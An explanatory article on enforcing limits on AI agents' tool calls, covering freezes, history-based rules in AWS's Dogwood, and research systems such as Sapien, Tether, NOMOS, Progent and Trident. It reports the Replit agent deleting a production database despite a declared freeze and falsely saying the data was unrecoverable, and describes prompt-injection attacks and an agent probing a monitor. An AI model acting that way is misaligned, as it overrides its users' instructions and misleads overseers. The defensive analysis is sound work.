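In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database during a freeze that existed only as text. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The deleted database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

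Lemkin seems to have been away at the time. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". Tianzhou's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (2026) puts the deletion at 4:26 a.m. In that account, some database queries had returned nothing, so the agent ran "npm run db:push", a command that changes a database's structure to match the program's code, and this removed every table.

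The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but Replit's rollback function restored it. On 20 July Lemkin tried again to stop the agent from changing code, and posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. He said the agent broke the new freeze within seconds of that post.

SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The biggest problem, according to SaaStr, was that the app used a single database for both development and live data, which the company had not realised. The agent therefore had direct access to live records while it was experimenting, and another warning would not have changed that.

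An enforced freeze would be a switch that the agent cannot reach, and a rule that tests it:

```
if freeze is on and call changes production data then deny
```

Where the rule is enforced matters, because the agent used an ordinary shell command, which a ban on a tool called delete_database would not have blocked. Tianzhou, whose company, Bytebase, sells database controls, recommends checking the SQL statements and rejecting any that delete a table or all of its rows. A simpler way to enforce a complete freeze is to make the agent's database account read-only until a person ends the freeze.

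Replit chose a permanent barrier; according to the company, the agent now cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. This protects live data at every hour, even when nobody remembered to declare a freeze. It does not stop the agent from rewriting the program during a freeze, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's other remedy, a mode for planning without making changes, would enforce a freeze either.

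### The clock as a stand-in for a person

A rule that limits a tool to office hours is based on the assumption that somebody is watching during those hours and nobody is watching outside them, and either part can be wrong. The rule also makes agents less useful, because much of their appeal is that they can work overnight. Allowing access only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays blocks the tool for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76% of the time.

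If the real concern is whether a reviewer is available, a rule can test that directly:

```
if      tool is issue_refund and a reviewer is on call    then ask
else if tool is issue_refund                              then deny
```

The two methods give different results in ordinary situations:

| Situation | Office-hours rule | On-call rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday at 11:00, and the only reviewer is ill | Allow | Deny, if the rota is up to date |
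| Sunday at 03:00, with a reviewer on night duty | Deny | Ask |
| A Thursday holiday, with the office closed | Allow, unless someone listed the date | Deny |
| The week after the clocks change | Possibly an hour out | No effect |

The on-call rule is more accurate, but the host has to query the staff rota and should treat a failed lookup as "nobody on call". Cedar's designers would probably object, as they do to isWorkingHours, that this moves part of the logic outside the policy. The objection is weaker here because a policy can't determine from the time alone whether someone is ill.

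An "ask" rule with a time limit tests whether anyone actually responds to a request, whereas a rota shows only who should. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, and normally blocking the operation if nobody replies. It treats the time of day as one signal of risk, along with the frequency of requests, where they come from and recent anomalies.

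An office-hours condition is mostly redundant for calls that already need approval, because of the time limit. It is more useful for calls that run without approval, such as refunds under $100, where staff can only notice a problem afterwards. But a person on duty may still be too slow to prevent the harm. The deletion at PocketOS happened on a Friday and took nine seconds, so someone on duty could have started the repairs sooner but could hardly have stopped it.

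Much overnight work can go ahead without a closed window. The retailer's agent can read messages, look up orders and queue refunds through request_refund overnight, and staff can release the money in the morning. A time-based rule is still right when the time itself matters, as with a contract that ends on a known date or a maintenance window that customers have agreed to.

### Evidence from software releases

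No published study has measured whether time-based rules reduce the harm that AI agents do. The nearest evidence comes from companies that freeze changes to their software. People wrote most of those changes, and the evidence mainly covers how many harmless changes a freeze delays.

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all changes during major live events such as American football games. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) found in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that about 5% of the changes Prime Video released to production led to an incident that required a formal review. If the blocked changes are as risky as those, the policy delays about 19 harmless changes for every harmful one.

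Kurup and colleagues then trained a model to identify risky changes from properties of the code, such as its complexity. In tests on 2,980 past changes, it identified 79% of the risky ones, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. A total freeze also stops the other 21%, but it delays every change. They intend the model to flag changes for engineers to review and have not yet tested it during live events.

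Meta holds back a share of changes that depends on the date, and uses a risk score to choose which ones. Abreu and colleagues used past data to check how many severe incidents this would have prevented, first with a simple statistical model that Meta already used and then with a language model trained on past changes.

| Period | Riskiest changes held back | Severe incidents caught by the simple model | By the language model |
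|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| Medium impact on users | 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| High impact, such as Black Friday | 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

Holding back changes at random would catch only 5%, 10% and 50% of the harmful changes. The score does much better than that, but the weekend setting still lets most of them through. None of this research compares the number of incidents in frozen and unfrozen periods. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because a freeze postpones changes and may only delay some of the incidents.

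Large companies nevertheless seem to be moving away from total freezes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that used to block every change during the holiday season but recently began judging changes by their risk. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), Meta first used its risk score to let low-risk changes through during a freeze. The score now also helps decide which AI-written changes qualify for automated review. By default, a change must be among the 20% with the lowest risk, or the lowest 50% if it comes from an approved source.

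The retailer could likewise make a rule stricter on certain days without blocking the tool. Its agent might issue refunds under $100 without approval on weekdays but only those under $40 at weekends, and send the rest to whoever is on call.

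## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

Most of the rules described so far test each call separately, so an agent can obey them all and still do something their author wanted to prevent. Suppose a customer complains to the online retailer about five items, and the agent issues five refunds of $90. Each refund is under the $100 limit, so the customer receives $450 without approval, although a single refund of $450 would have needed approval from a member of staff.

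A history-based rule has a condition that depends on the agent's earlier actions. If the retailer caps the total at $300, the policy engine adds each new refund to the earlier ones before it decides:

| Refund | Amount | Total including this refund | $100 limit alone | With the $300 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | $90 | Allow | Allow |
| Second | $90 | $180 | Allow | Allow |
| Third | $90 | $270 | Allow | Allow |
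| Fourth | $90 | $360 | Allow | Deny |

The fifth refund fails too, so the customer gets $270 and staff can look into the rest.

Tests that check one call at a time also miss other mistakes. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, makes up a different account number and sends the money there. It also describes one that approves an insurance claim and denies it seconds later. Each of these calls would be acceptable by itself.

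### Dogwood's record of a session

Cedar cannot express the $300 cap, because it makes the same decision on the same request regardless of what happened before. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier calls. AgentCore supports it, and existing Cedar policies still work. Requests are still denied by default, and a forbid still overrides a permit. AWS calls the new rules "temporal policies", but they depend on the agent's history rather than the current time.

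The gateway records up to three kinds of event for each call. A "request" event contains the arguments. A "response" event, which also contains the result, follows if the tool succeeds, and an "error" event follows if the engine refuses the call or the tool fails. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators for searching these events:

| Operator | What it finds | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
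| formerly | Whether a matching event occurred within a set period | The agent looked up this order in the past hour |
| since | Whether a condition has held ever since an earlier event | No refund has gone out since the last approval |
| count | The number of matching events | More than three refunds in five minutes |
| sum | The total of one argument across matching events | Refunds of more than $300 altogether |

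With AgentCore's long names shortened, the cap looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long). (
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (moment: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          input.amount: refund, eventResource: resource } && tp(moment))))
    == paid && paid > 300)
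};
```

The innermost part finds every refund request from the past 24 hours, with its amount and time. Without the time, five refunds of $90 would count as one. The sum includes the current request, so the forbid rule takes effect on the fourth refund, not the fifth. The existing permit rule for refunds under $100 is unchanged.

The comparison sign needs care because it determines whether a total exactly equal to the limit is allowed. The rule above allows a total of exactly $300, and a similar rule in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* allows exactly $50,000. But an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* refuses a transfer if the total would be "at least" the threshold, so with a threshold of 3,000 it refuses the third transfer of 1,000, which would bring the total to exactly 3,000.

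Dogwood's notation is based on metric first-order temporal logic, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, describes an earlier program that checks a system's log against formulas in this logic and reports every violation. Before a call runs, Dogwood checks whether the condition on the history holds and adds the result to the Cedar request. Cedar then decides whether to allow the call.

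The same operators can enforce an order of actions. The retailer could permit issue_refund only if lookup_order has returned the same order number within the past hour, which would block a refund on an order the model had invented. The lookup needs its own permit, because a refused lookup produces an error event instead of a response. A rule can also block one action after another has occurred. In an example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a healthcare agent that has opened a patient's record cannot call outside services for the rest of the session.

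### Approval for one exact action

History also lets a rule test whether a person has approved a call. AWS's documentation illustrates this with a rule for selling shares:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SellShares", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveSale"::response{
    output.approved: true,
    input.shares: context.input.shares,
    input.stock: context.input.stock,
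    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

The fields on the left belong to the earlier approval, and context.input contains the arguments of the sale the agent is now requesting. The engine permits the sale only if an approval from the past hour names the same stock and exactly the same number of shares.

This gives AgentCore a workable form of "ask", which Cedar alone lacks. For the kettle refund, the agent could call a tool named approve_refund with the order number and the amount, $180. The tool would show these details to a member of staff and return the answer. If they approved, the engine would then permit only a refund of $180 on that order. If a planted instruction later led the agent to change the amount, the approval would no longer match. The approval doesn't guarantee that the member of staff judged the refund well. The tool must get its answer from a person, because the engine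 only reads what the tool returns.

The share-sale rule has a gap, because a sale does not use up the approval. For an hour, the agent can sell another 100 shares of the same stock as often as it likes. AWS's guide to writing these rules closes the gap with the "since" operator. Adapted to refunds, the condition would be:

```
!Action::"issue_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id }
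since within 1h
Action::"approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true }
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition is true if a person approved this refund within the past hour and no refund on the order has gone through since then. Once the refund succeeds, the condition becomes false and a second refund needs a new approval.

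Rule writers can easily leave out the part that ties an approval to an action. In a banking example, AWS requires an adviser's approval for each trade over $25,000. The rule correctly allows each approval to be used only once, but it does not compare the trade with what the adviser approved, so approval for a $26,000 trade could be used for a $60,000 one instead. It also reads the word "approved" from the arguments of the approval call, which the agent might have written itself. The share-sale rule is safer because it reads the word from the tool's response.

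### Where the history stops

In AgentCore, a history-based rule covers only one session, which is a series of calls with the same session ID. The application that calls the gateway chooses this ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, but then a customer who closes the chat and opens another gets a fresh $300 allowance. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. Normally the caller is the host, so a misled model cannot pick a new ID itself. An agent with a shell might be able to if it found the gateway's access token and wrote its own requests, much as the agent at PocketOS did with the token for Railway.

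The retailer could instead give each customer a permanent ID, so that the cap applies across conversations. AWS suggests this for daily limits. But the engine handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, so calls from several conversations with the same customer would have to queue. AWS therefore advises keeping sessions narrow, which conflicts with using them for broad limits.

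The gateway also combines the session ID with the caller's identity, so two users who choose the same ID have separate histories. Without authentication, they share a history, and one user's refunds count towards the other's limit.

A condition can look back at most 24 hours, so a weekly cap is impossible. The window slides, so a refund paid at 10:00 drops out of the 24-hour total at 10:00 the next day, not at midnight. AWS plans to add windows that follow the calendar, according to InfoQ.

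Adding or changing a history-based rule ends every open session, because the recorded events may no longer fit the new rules. The next call fails with an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. Any unused approvals are also lost. Because the history is empty, a stricter rule can briefly allow more than the old one did. If an administrator lowers the cap from $300 to $200 at noon, an agent that has already paid a customer $270 can pay that customer another $200.

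The payment system is a better place than the gateway to enforce a firm limit on money, because it records every refund on an order, whichever agent, session or employee issued it. Dogwood is better suited to checking the sequence of steps within a task and catching an agent that repeats itself.

### Sapien's permitted sequences

With Dogwood, a reader has to work out the permitted sequence of actions from several separate rules. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take a different approach, which they described in October 2026. A Sapien policy sets out every permitted sequence for a task in one expression, and the engine refuses any call that does not fit. The notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text:

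| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a . b | First a, then b |
| a + b | Either a or b |
| a* | a, any number of times |
| a \|\| b | Both a and b, with their steps in any mixture |
| a@x | Call a and store its arguments and result as x |

For the kettle, a policy might look like this:

```
lookup_order(order_id="K-1042")@order .
issue_refund(order_id="K-1042", amount=PREDICATE(is_price))

def is_price(amount):
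    return amount == order.result["price"]
```

The agent may look up the order once and then issue one refund for the price in the record. A refund fails if it comes before the lookup or is for any other amount. A second refund also fails because the expression allows only one, so this policy needs no separate cap.

Because the permitted sequence differs by task, a language model drafts a new policy for each task before the agent starts. It receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text that the agent reads later cannot influence the draft. The necessary steps cannot be inferred from some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". In these cases, the model leaves a placeholder and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, although the user chose to trust the list.

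The engine often cannot determine right away which step a call belongs to. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob, and both tasks begin with a search of the inbox. After the first search, the engine keeps track of two possibilities, that the search was for the invoice and that it was for Bob's message. When the agent tries to forward an email, the engine checks the email against each possibility, drops those that do not fit, and refuses the call only if none are left.

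Sapien has no "ask" outcome. It returns a refused call to the agent along with the failed test, so that the agent can try again. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation step for dangerous actions that are within the task.

The researchers tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy left the attacker any way to reach their goal. For comparison, they had the same models draft a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

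| Test | Attacks blocked by a list of tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These figures are not comparable with ActGov's, because in that test the agents resisted most attacks without help. They also do not measure how much the history contributes, because the list of tools ignores both arguments and earlier calls, and Tiffany and colleagues did not test a version that checked arguments but ignored history. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien would have missed depended on the meaning of the content, such as false statements in a file that the agent had permission to write.

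The restrictions had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, the success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

The effect on running time was larger. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 to draft the policy, compared with 577 with the list of tools and 548 with no policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds, depending on the model, to 66–144 seconds. Checking a call against the history took less than a millisecond unless the policy required querying a language model. A company that runs the same few tasks every day could probably avoid most of the delay by reusing policies, which Tiffany and colleagues suggest as a future improvement.

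### Tether's labels on files

Dogwood and Sapien work best when a tool's name and arguments reveal what a call will do. A shell command may not reveal this, and its effect can also depend on what happened to a file earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to an outside site but not a sensitive list of servers.

| Step | Command | Label on the report beforehand | Decision |
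|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the server list over the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report "Sensitive" |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, so a test of the command alone can't tell them apart. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues described in November 2026, instead stores a confidentiality label for every file. The labels, from least to most strict, are "Public", "Internal", "Sensitive" and "Secret". A copy takes the label of its source, and a file made from several sources takes the strictest of their labels. When the agent reads a file into its context, the context takes the file's label if that label is stricter than its current one. Anything the agent writes afterwards takes the context's label.

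Like the shell that Kim and colleagues built, Tether runs each command but holds back its file changes and network requests until it has checked them. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or send data, and translates them into 11 basic actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy forbids any of these actions, Tether discards everything the command did.

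A Dogwood rule could also block step 3 by searching for a copy from the server list to the report. If the agent copied the list through a temporary file, however, the author would need a second pattern, and a third for two temporary files. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, which comes to 39 for three kinds of action and three copies. The author could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent had read the server list, but this would also block harmless reports. Tether needs one rule for chains of any length. On the other hand, it does not yet count actions, so it cannot enforce the $300 cap.

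Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved several properties of the language itself, including that adding a more permissive rule cannot undo a denial and that a refused action leaves every label unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests, including that "Secret" data never leaves the local machine and network, however many steps the agent takes.

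The proofs cover sequences of the basic actions, but they do not establish that Tether translates every system call correctly or that someone has labelled the right files. The evidence for the translation comes from tests, and it is good but weaker than a proof. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent that tried to get around the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers repaired the gaps. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

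They then replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, and compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
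| Auto mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score applies only to runs whose actions Tether can model, which excludes background processes and database queries. Tether can block those outright but cannot follow data through them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a judgment about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. They also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

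Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a search of the whole disk. Such a search opens secret files, so Tether has to treat them as read. The paper gives no running times, but it says the system-call tracer slowed the experiments and that faster tracers exist.

### Stored events, parallel calls and unclear rules

A history-based rule depends on a reliable record of what the agent has done. According to InfoQ, Dogwood requires trustworthy timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers, among other things. The record contains the arguments of past calls, which can be sensitive, so a company also has to decide how long to keep it. AgentCore manages the record for its customers and deletes events after 24 hours. A company that runs Dogwood itself would have to build its own system for keeping the record, and AWS says its free interpreter is for testing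 only. Checking a rule can also take longer as the record grows.

A spending cap can fail when an agent makes calls in parallel. In AWS's example, an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third. Adding up requests is safer but can be too strict, because a refund that the payment system rejects still counts toward the cap.

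This fix does not work for one-use approvals. Their rule has to check for completed refunds, not requested ones, because otherwise the current request would cancel its own approval. Two identical refunds sent together could therefore both run on one approval if the engine checked the second before the first finished. The host can prevent this by sending refunds one at a time.

The rules are also harder to understand, even for AWS, which designed the language. Its banking example includes a rule that should stop an agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser. As published, the rule permits trades only if the adviser has *not* been in contact for 15 minutes. Another rule should cap the total value of trades at $60,000, but it adds up an argument of the price-lookup tool, so trades never count towards the cap.

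A third mistake affects the whole set. In Dogwood, as in Cedar, one true permit is enough to allow a call unless a forbid applies. But AWS writes its requirements for trades as separate permits and states that a call proceeds if all the policies permit it. The rule about approvals permits any trade under $25,000, so an agent could make such trades without a recent price and without limit. Writing each requirement as a forbid would fix this.

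AWS offers software that analyses Cedar policies mathematically, but it cannot analyse conditions on history. Tether's proofs show that such analysis is possible for some history-based rules, though whoever writes the policy must first state in Lean what it should guarantee. The retailer would do better to use history-based rules only when a single call doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to allow it. A cap on repeated refunds and a one-use approval both need history, but plain Cedar can limit the size of a single refund without it.

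## Writing, testing and maintaining the rules

Before a policy engine can enforce a rule, somebody has to turn an intention into exact conditions, and the mistakes in AWS's banking example show that even experts get this wrong. The rules can come from three sources:

| Source | What the author works from | When the rules change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator, by hand | Knowledge of the business and its tools | When someone edits them | Takes skilled time, and the author may forget a case |
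| Translation of the company's written policy | The policy document | When the document changes | Can miss or misread a sentence |
| A language model's draft for each task | The user's request and the list of tools | With every task, and sometimes during it | A vague request gives the model little to go on |

The online retailer can write its refund rules by hand because they involve few tools and only two limits. A company with a long policy document and dozens of tools has a stronger reason to automate writing its rules.

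### Translating a written policy with NOMOS

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns policy sentences into rules for tool calls. A person first prepares a list of conditions that software can test, such as "the ticket is basic economy". NOMOS, which they described in October 2026, then works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, using only conditions from the list. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
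3. Ordinary code checks every proposed rule, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and drops those that too few of the five attempts produced.
4. The compiler saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For example, an airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The model proposes a rule that blocks the tool update_reservation_flights when the ticket is basic economy. The code confirms that the tool exists and accepts a reservation number, which it needs to look up the ticket.

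The third step matters because many of the proposed rules could not have worked. Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The model proposed 79 rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy, including duplicates from the five attempts.

| Fault | Airline | Retail | What the compiler does |
|---|---|---|---|
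| The rule covers "all tools", and nothing shows which ones it should cover | 11 | 2 | Rejects it |
| The rule tests an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 | Removes the tool from the rule |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | Rejects it |
| The rule demands confirmation for reads | 5 | 0 | Limits it to writes |
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Exempts that tool |
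| Share of proposed rules with a fault | 37% | 13% | |

The last fault would have made the shop's agent unusable. Its policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, by email address or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up, until the agent had identified the customer, so the agent could never have identified anyone.

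After the checks, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A larger model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks are still needed even with a better translator.

### Why the agent's claims never count as facts

The finished rules test facts that NOMOS collects during the conversation. NOMOS takes these facts only from the fields of real tool results and the customer's own messages. If an agent reads a planted note saying that the customer has approved a transfer and repeats this as fact, NOMOS does not record the agent's statement, so a rule that requires the customer's approval still blocks the transfer.

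A confirmation also covers only one attempt. In one recorded conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the agent's data format, and the agent tried again without asking. NOMOS blocked the second attempt because an agent that retries by itself can end up doing something the customer didn't approve.

NOMOS has two kinds of rule: a "precondition" blocks a call until its condition is true, and a "forbidden" rule blocks a call only while its condition is true. A missing fact therefore blocks the call under a precondition but lets it through under a forbidden rule, much as an error disables a forbid in Cedar. For this reason, the compiler prefers preconditions for confirmations and permissions.

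Attackers can still exploit rules that rely on structured data. One of the banking rules allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker could get into that history by sending the user a small payment, and the rule would then allow payments to the attacker. Yu and colleagues did not test this attack, but they advise companies to add further conditions to any rule that relies on such records.

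### How well the translated rules worked

The agent in the main tests ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model. To keep the evaluation independent, the researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | NOMOS, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
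| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The size of the improvement depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. These figures assume that it requires a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" covers a whole list of announced changes, the rates without rules fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with NOMOS are 2.6% and 5.3%. With the rules, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks, because most of the changes the rules stopped would have made the task fail. The differences in completed tasks are too small to be statistically reliable. The airline agent did show a statistically reliable improvement on a stricter measure, which requires it to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

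The agent did no better with the 16 hand-written airline rules, completing 42.8% of tasks. Like the translated rules, they mistakenly block every change to a basic economy booking, although another clause lets those customers pay for a better cabin on the same flights.

The compiler's omissions are harder to notice than its errors. It produced candidate rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop's twelve. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail test, 21 concerned two clauses for which it had produced no rule. One of those clauses limits where a refund may go. A company that translates its policy this way should therefore check the document sentence by sentence for clauses without a rule.

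Translated rules can also prevent an agent from doing much of its useful work, depending on the tasks it is given. AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas. In banking, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero and completed tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the tasks that use Slack, attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The Slack rules allowed the agent to contact only people and addresses that the user had named, while most of the tasks required it to act on something it had found by reading.

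### Rules from plain English in AgentCore

AgentCore also translates English into rules, but the administrator writes new sentences for it instead of supplying an existing document. In an example from AWS's guide *Writing policies in natural language*, a sentence that lets the user "refund-agent" pay refunds below $500 becomes a single Cedar permit. The guide warns against vague wording such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against conditions like "A or B and C", which can mean two things.

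A language model writes the Cedar text, which then goes through two automatic checks. The first confirms that the tools and arguments exist. The second looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. AWS reports that this makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

Neither check can add a condition the administrator forgot. One of the guide's examples of a bad sentence lets administrators update insurance coverage without requiring that the insurance policy be active. The sentence is clear and would produce a valid rule, but the rule would allow too much. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* therefore advises people to review the drafts and first test them without enforcement.

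### Progent's policy for each task

Fixed rules have to cover every task an agent might receive, so they permit more than any one task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead have a language model write a policy for each task. A Progent rule has four parts:

- an effect, "allow" or "forbid";
- the name of a tool;
- conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a maximum amount or a fixed recipient;
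- a fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an explanation to the agent.

Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. By default it returns an explanation of the refusal, so that the agent can try something else.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The model drafts the first policy from this request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have written. This policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more permissions.

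After each tool call, the model decides from the request and the call whether the policy might need to change. It does not see the tool's result at this stage, so planted text cannot influence that decision. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Progent then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the new policy P′ allows, the new one takes effect automatically only if

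A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The old policy must already allow every call that the new policy allows. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval.

| What the agent has read | Proposed change | Result of the comparison | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's list of tasks | Allow reading recent emails and posting to Slack | Wider | Progent asks for approval |
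| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrower | Progent applies it |
| An email with a planted request to forward the inbox | Allow email to the attacker, if the text deceives the model | Wider | Progent asks for approval |

A deceived model therefore cannot add a permission by itself. But the solver cannot distinguish the first request for approval from the third, so a person has to.

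### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The share of tasks completed fell slightly on AgentDojo, from 79.4% to 76.3% according to figures Yu and colleagues cite, and stayed about the same on ASB.

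In these tests Progent approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates come from the model's drafting without human review. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every wider one, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness.

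Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions and needed approval. The share of tasks that interrupt the user can be higher, because one task can involve many updates. When the developers of Trident, a later system, ran Progent on AgentDojo with four other models, it required approval between 1.06 and 1.62 times per attacked task.

A policy based on the user's request is weaker when the request leaves out a key detail. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their small model, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks were on two tasks. One was "pay the bill, like last month", which does not name an account, so the policy could not restrict the payee. NOMOS blocked the attacks on both tasks because its rule about payees came from the bank's policy and applied however the user worded the request. In the other task,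 which was to pay a bill stored in a file, NOMOS also blocked the genuine payment.

### Trident's nested policies

*Progent* lets a company add permanent rules, which it checks first. The policy for the task applies only to calls that those rules neither allow nor forbid. It therefore cannot permit a call that the company forbids, but it also cannot restrict one that the company allows.

*Trident* (2026), which describes a system from November 2026, nests the policies instead, so that each layer can only narrow the one outside it:

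1. The root policy covers every task. An administrator writes it, and neither the agent nor the user can change it.
2. The task ceiling limits what the current task may involve. A language model writes it from the user's request.
3. The task policy contains what the agent may do at the moment.

An ordinary call has to pass the root policy, the ceiling and the task policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three approved suppliers, and the ceiling allows one such payment. At first the task policy allows none, because the agent does not yet know which supplier sent the invoice.

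A template that the administrator wrote in advance fills the gap. It permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from the supplier records. Once the agent has looked up the caterer there, Trident puts the caterer's account into the template and allows the payment. If a planted sentence in the email gives a different account, the payment fails because that account did not come from the records. The email can still influence the amount, up to the limit.

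Unlike Progent's model, the model that writes Trident's policies never reads tool results or the agent's requests, so planted text can't reach it. The part of the agent that plans its actions doesn't read untrusted text either. A separate model reads that text and returns answers in a fixed form, such as "yes" or a choice from three suppliers.

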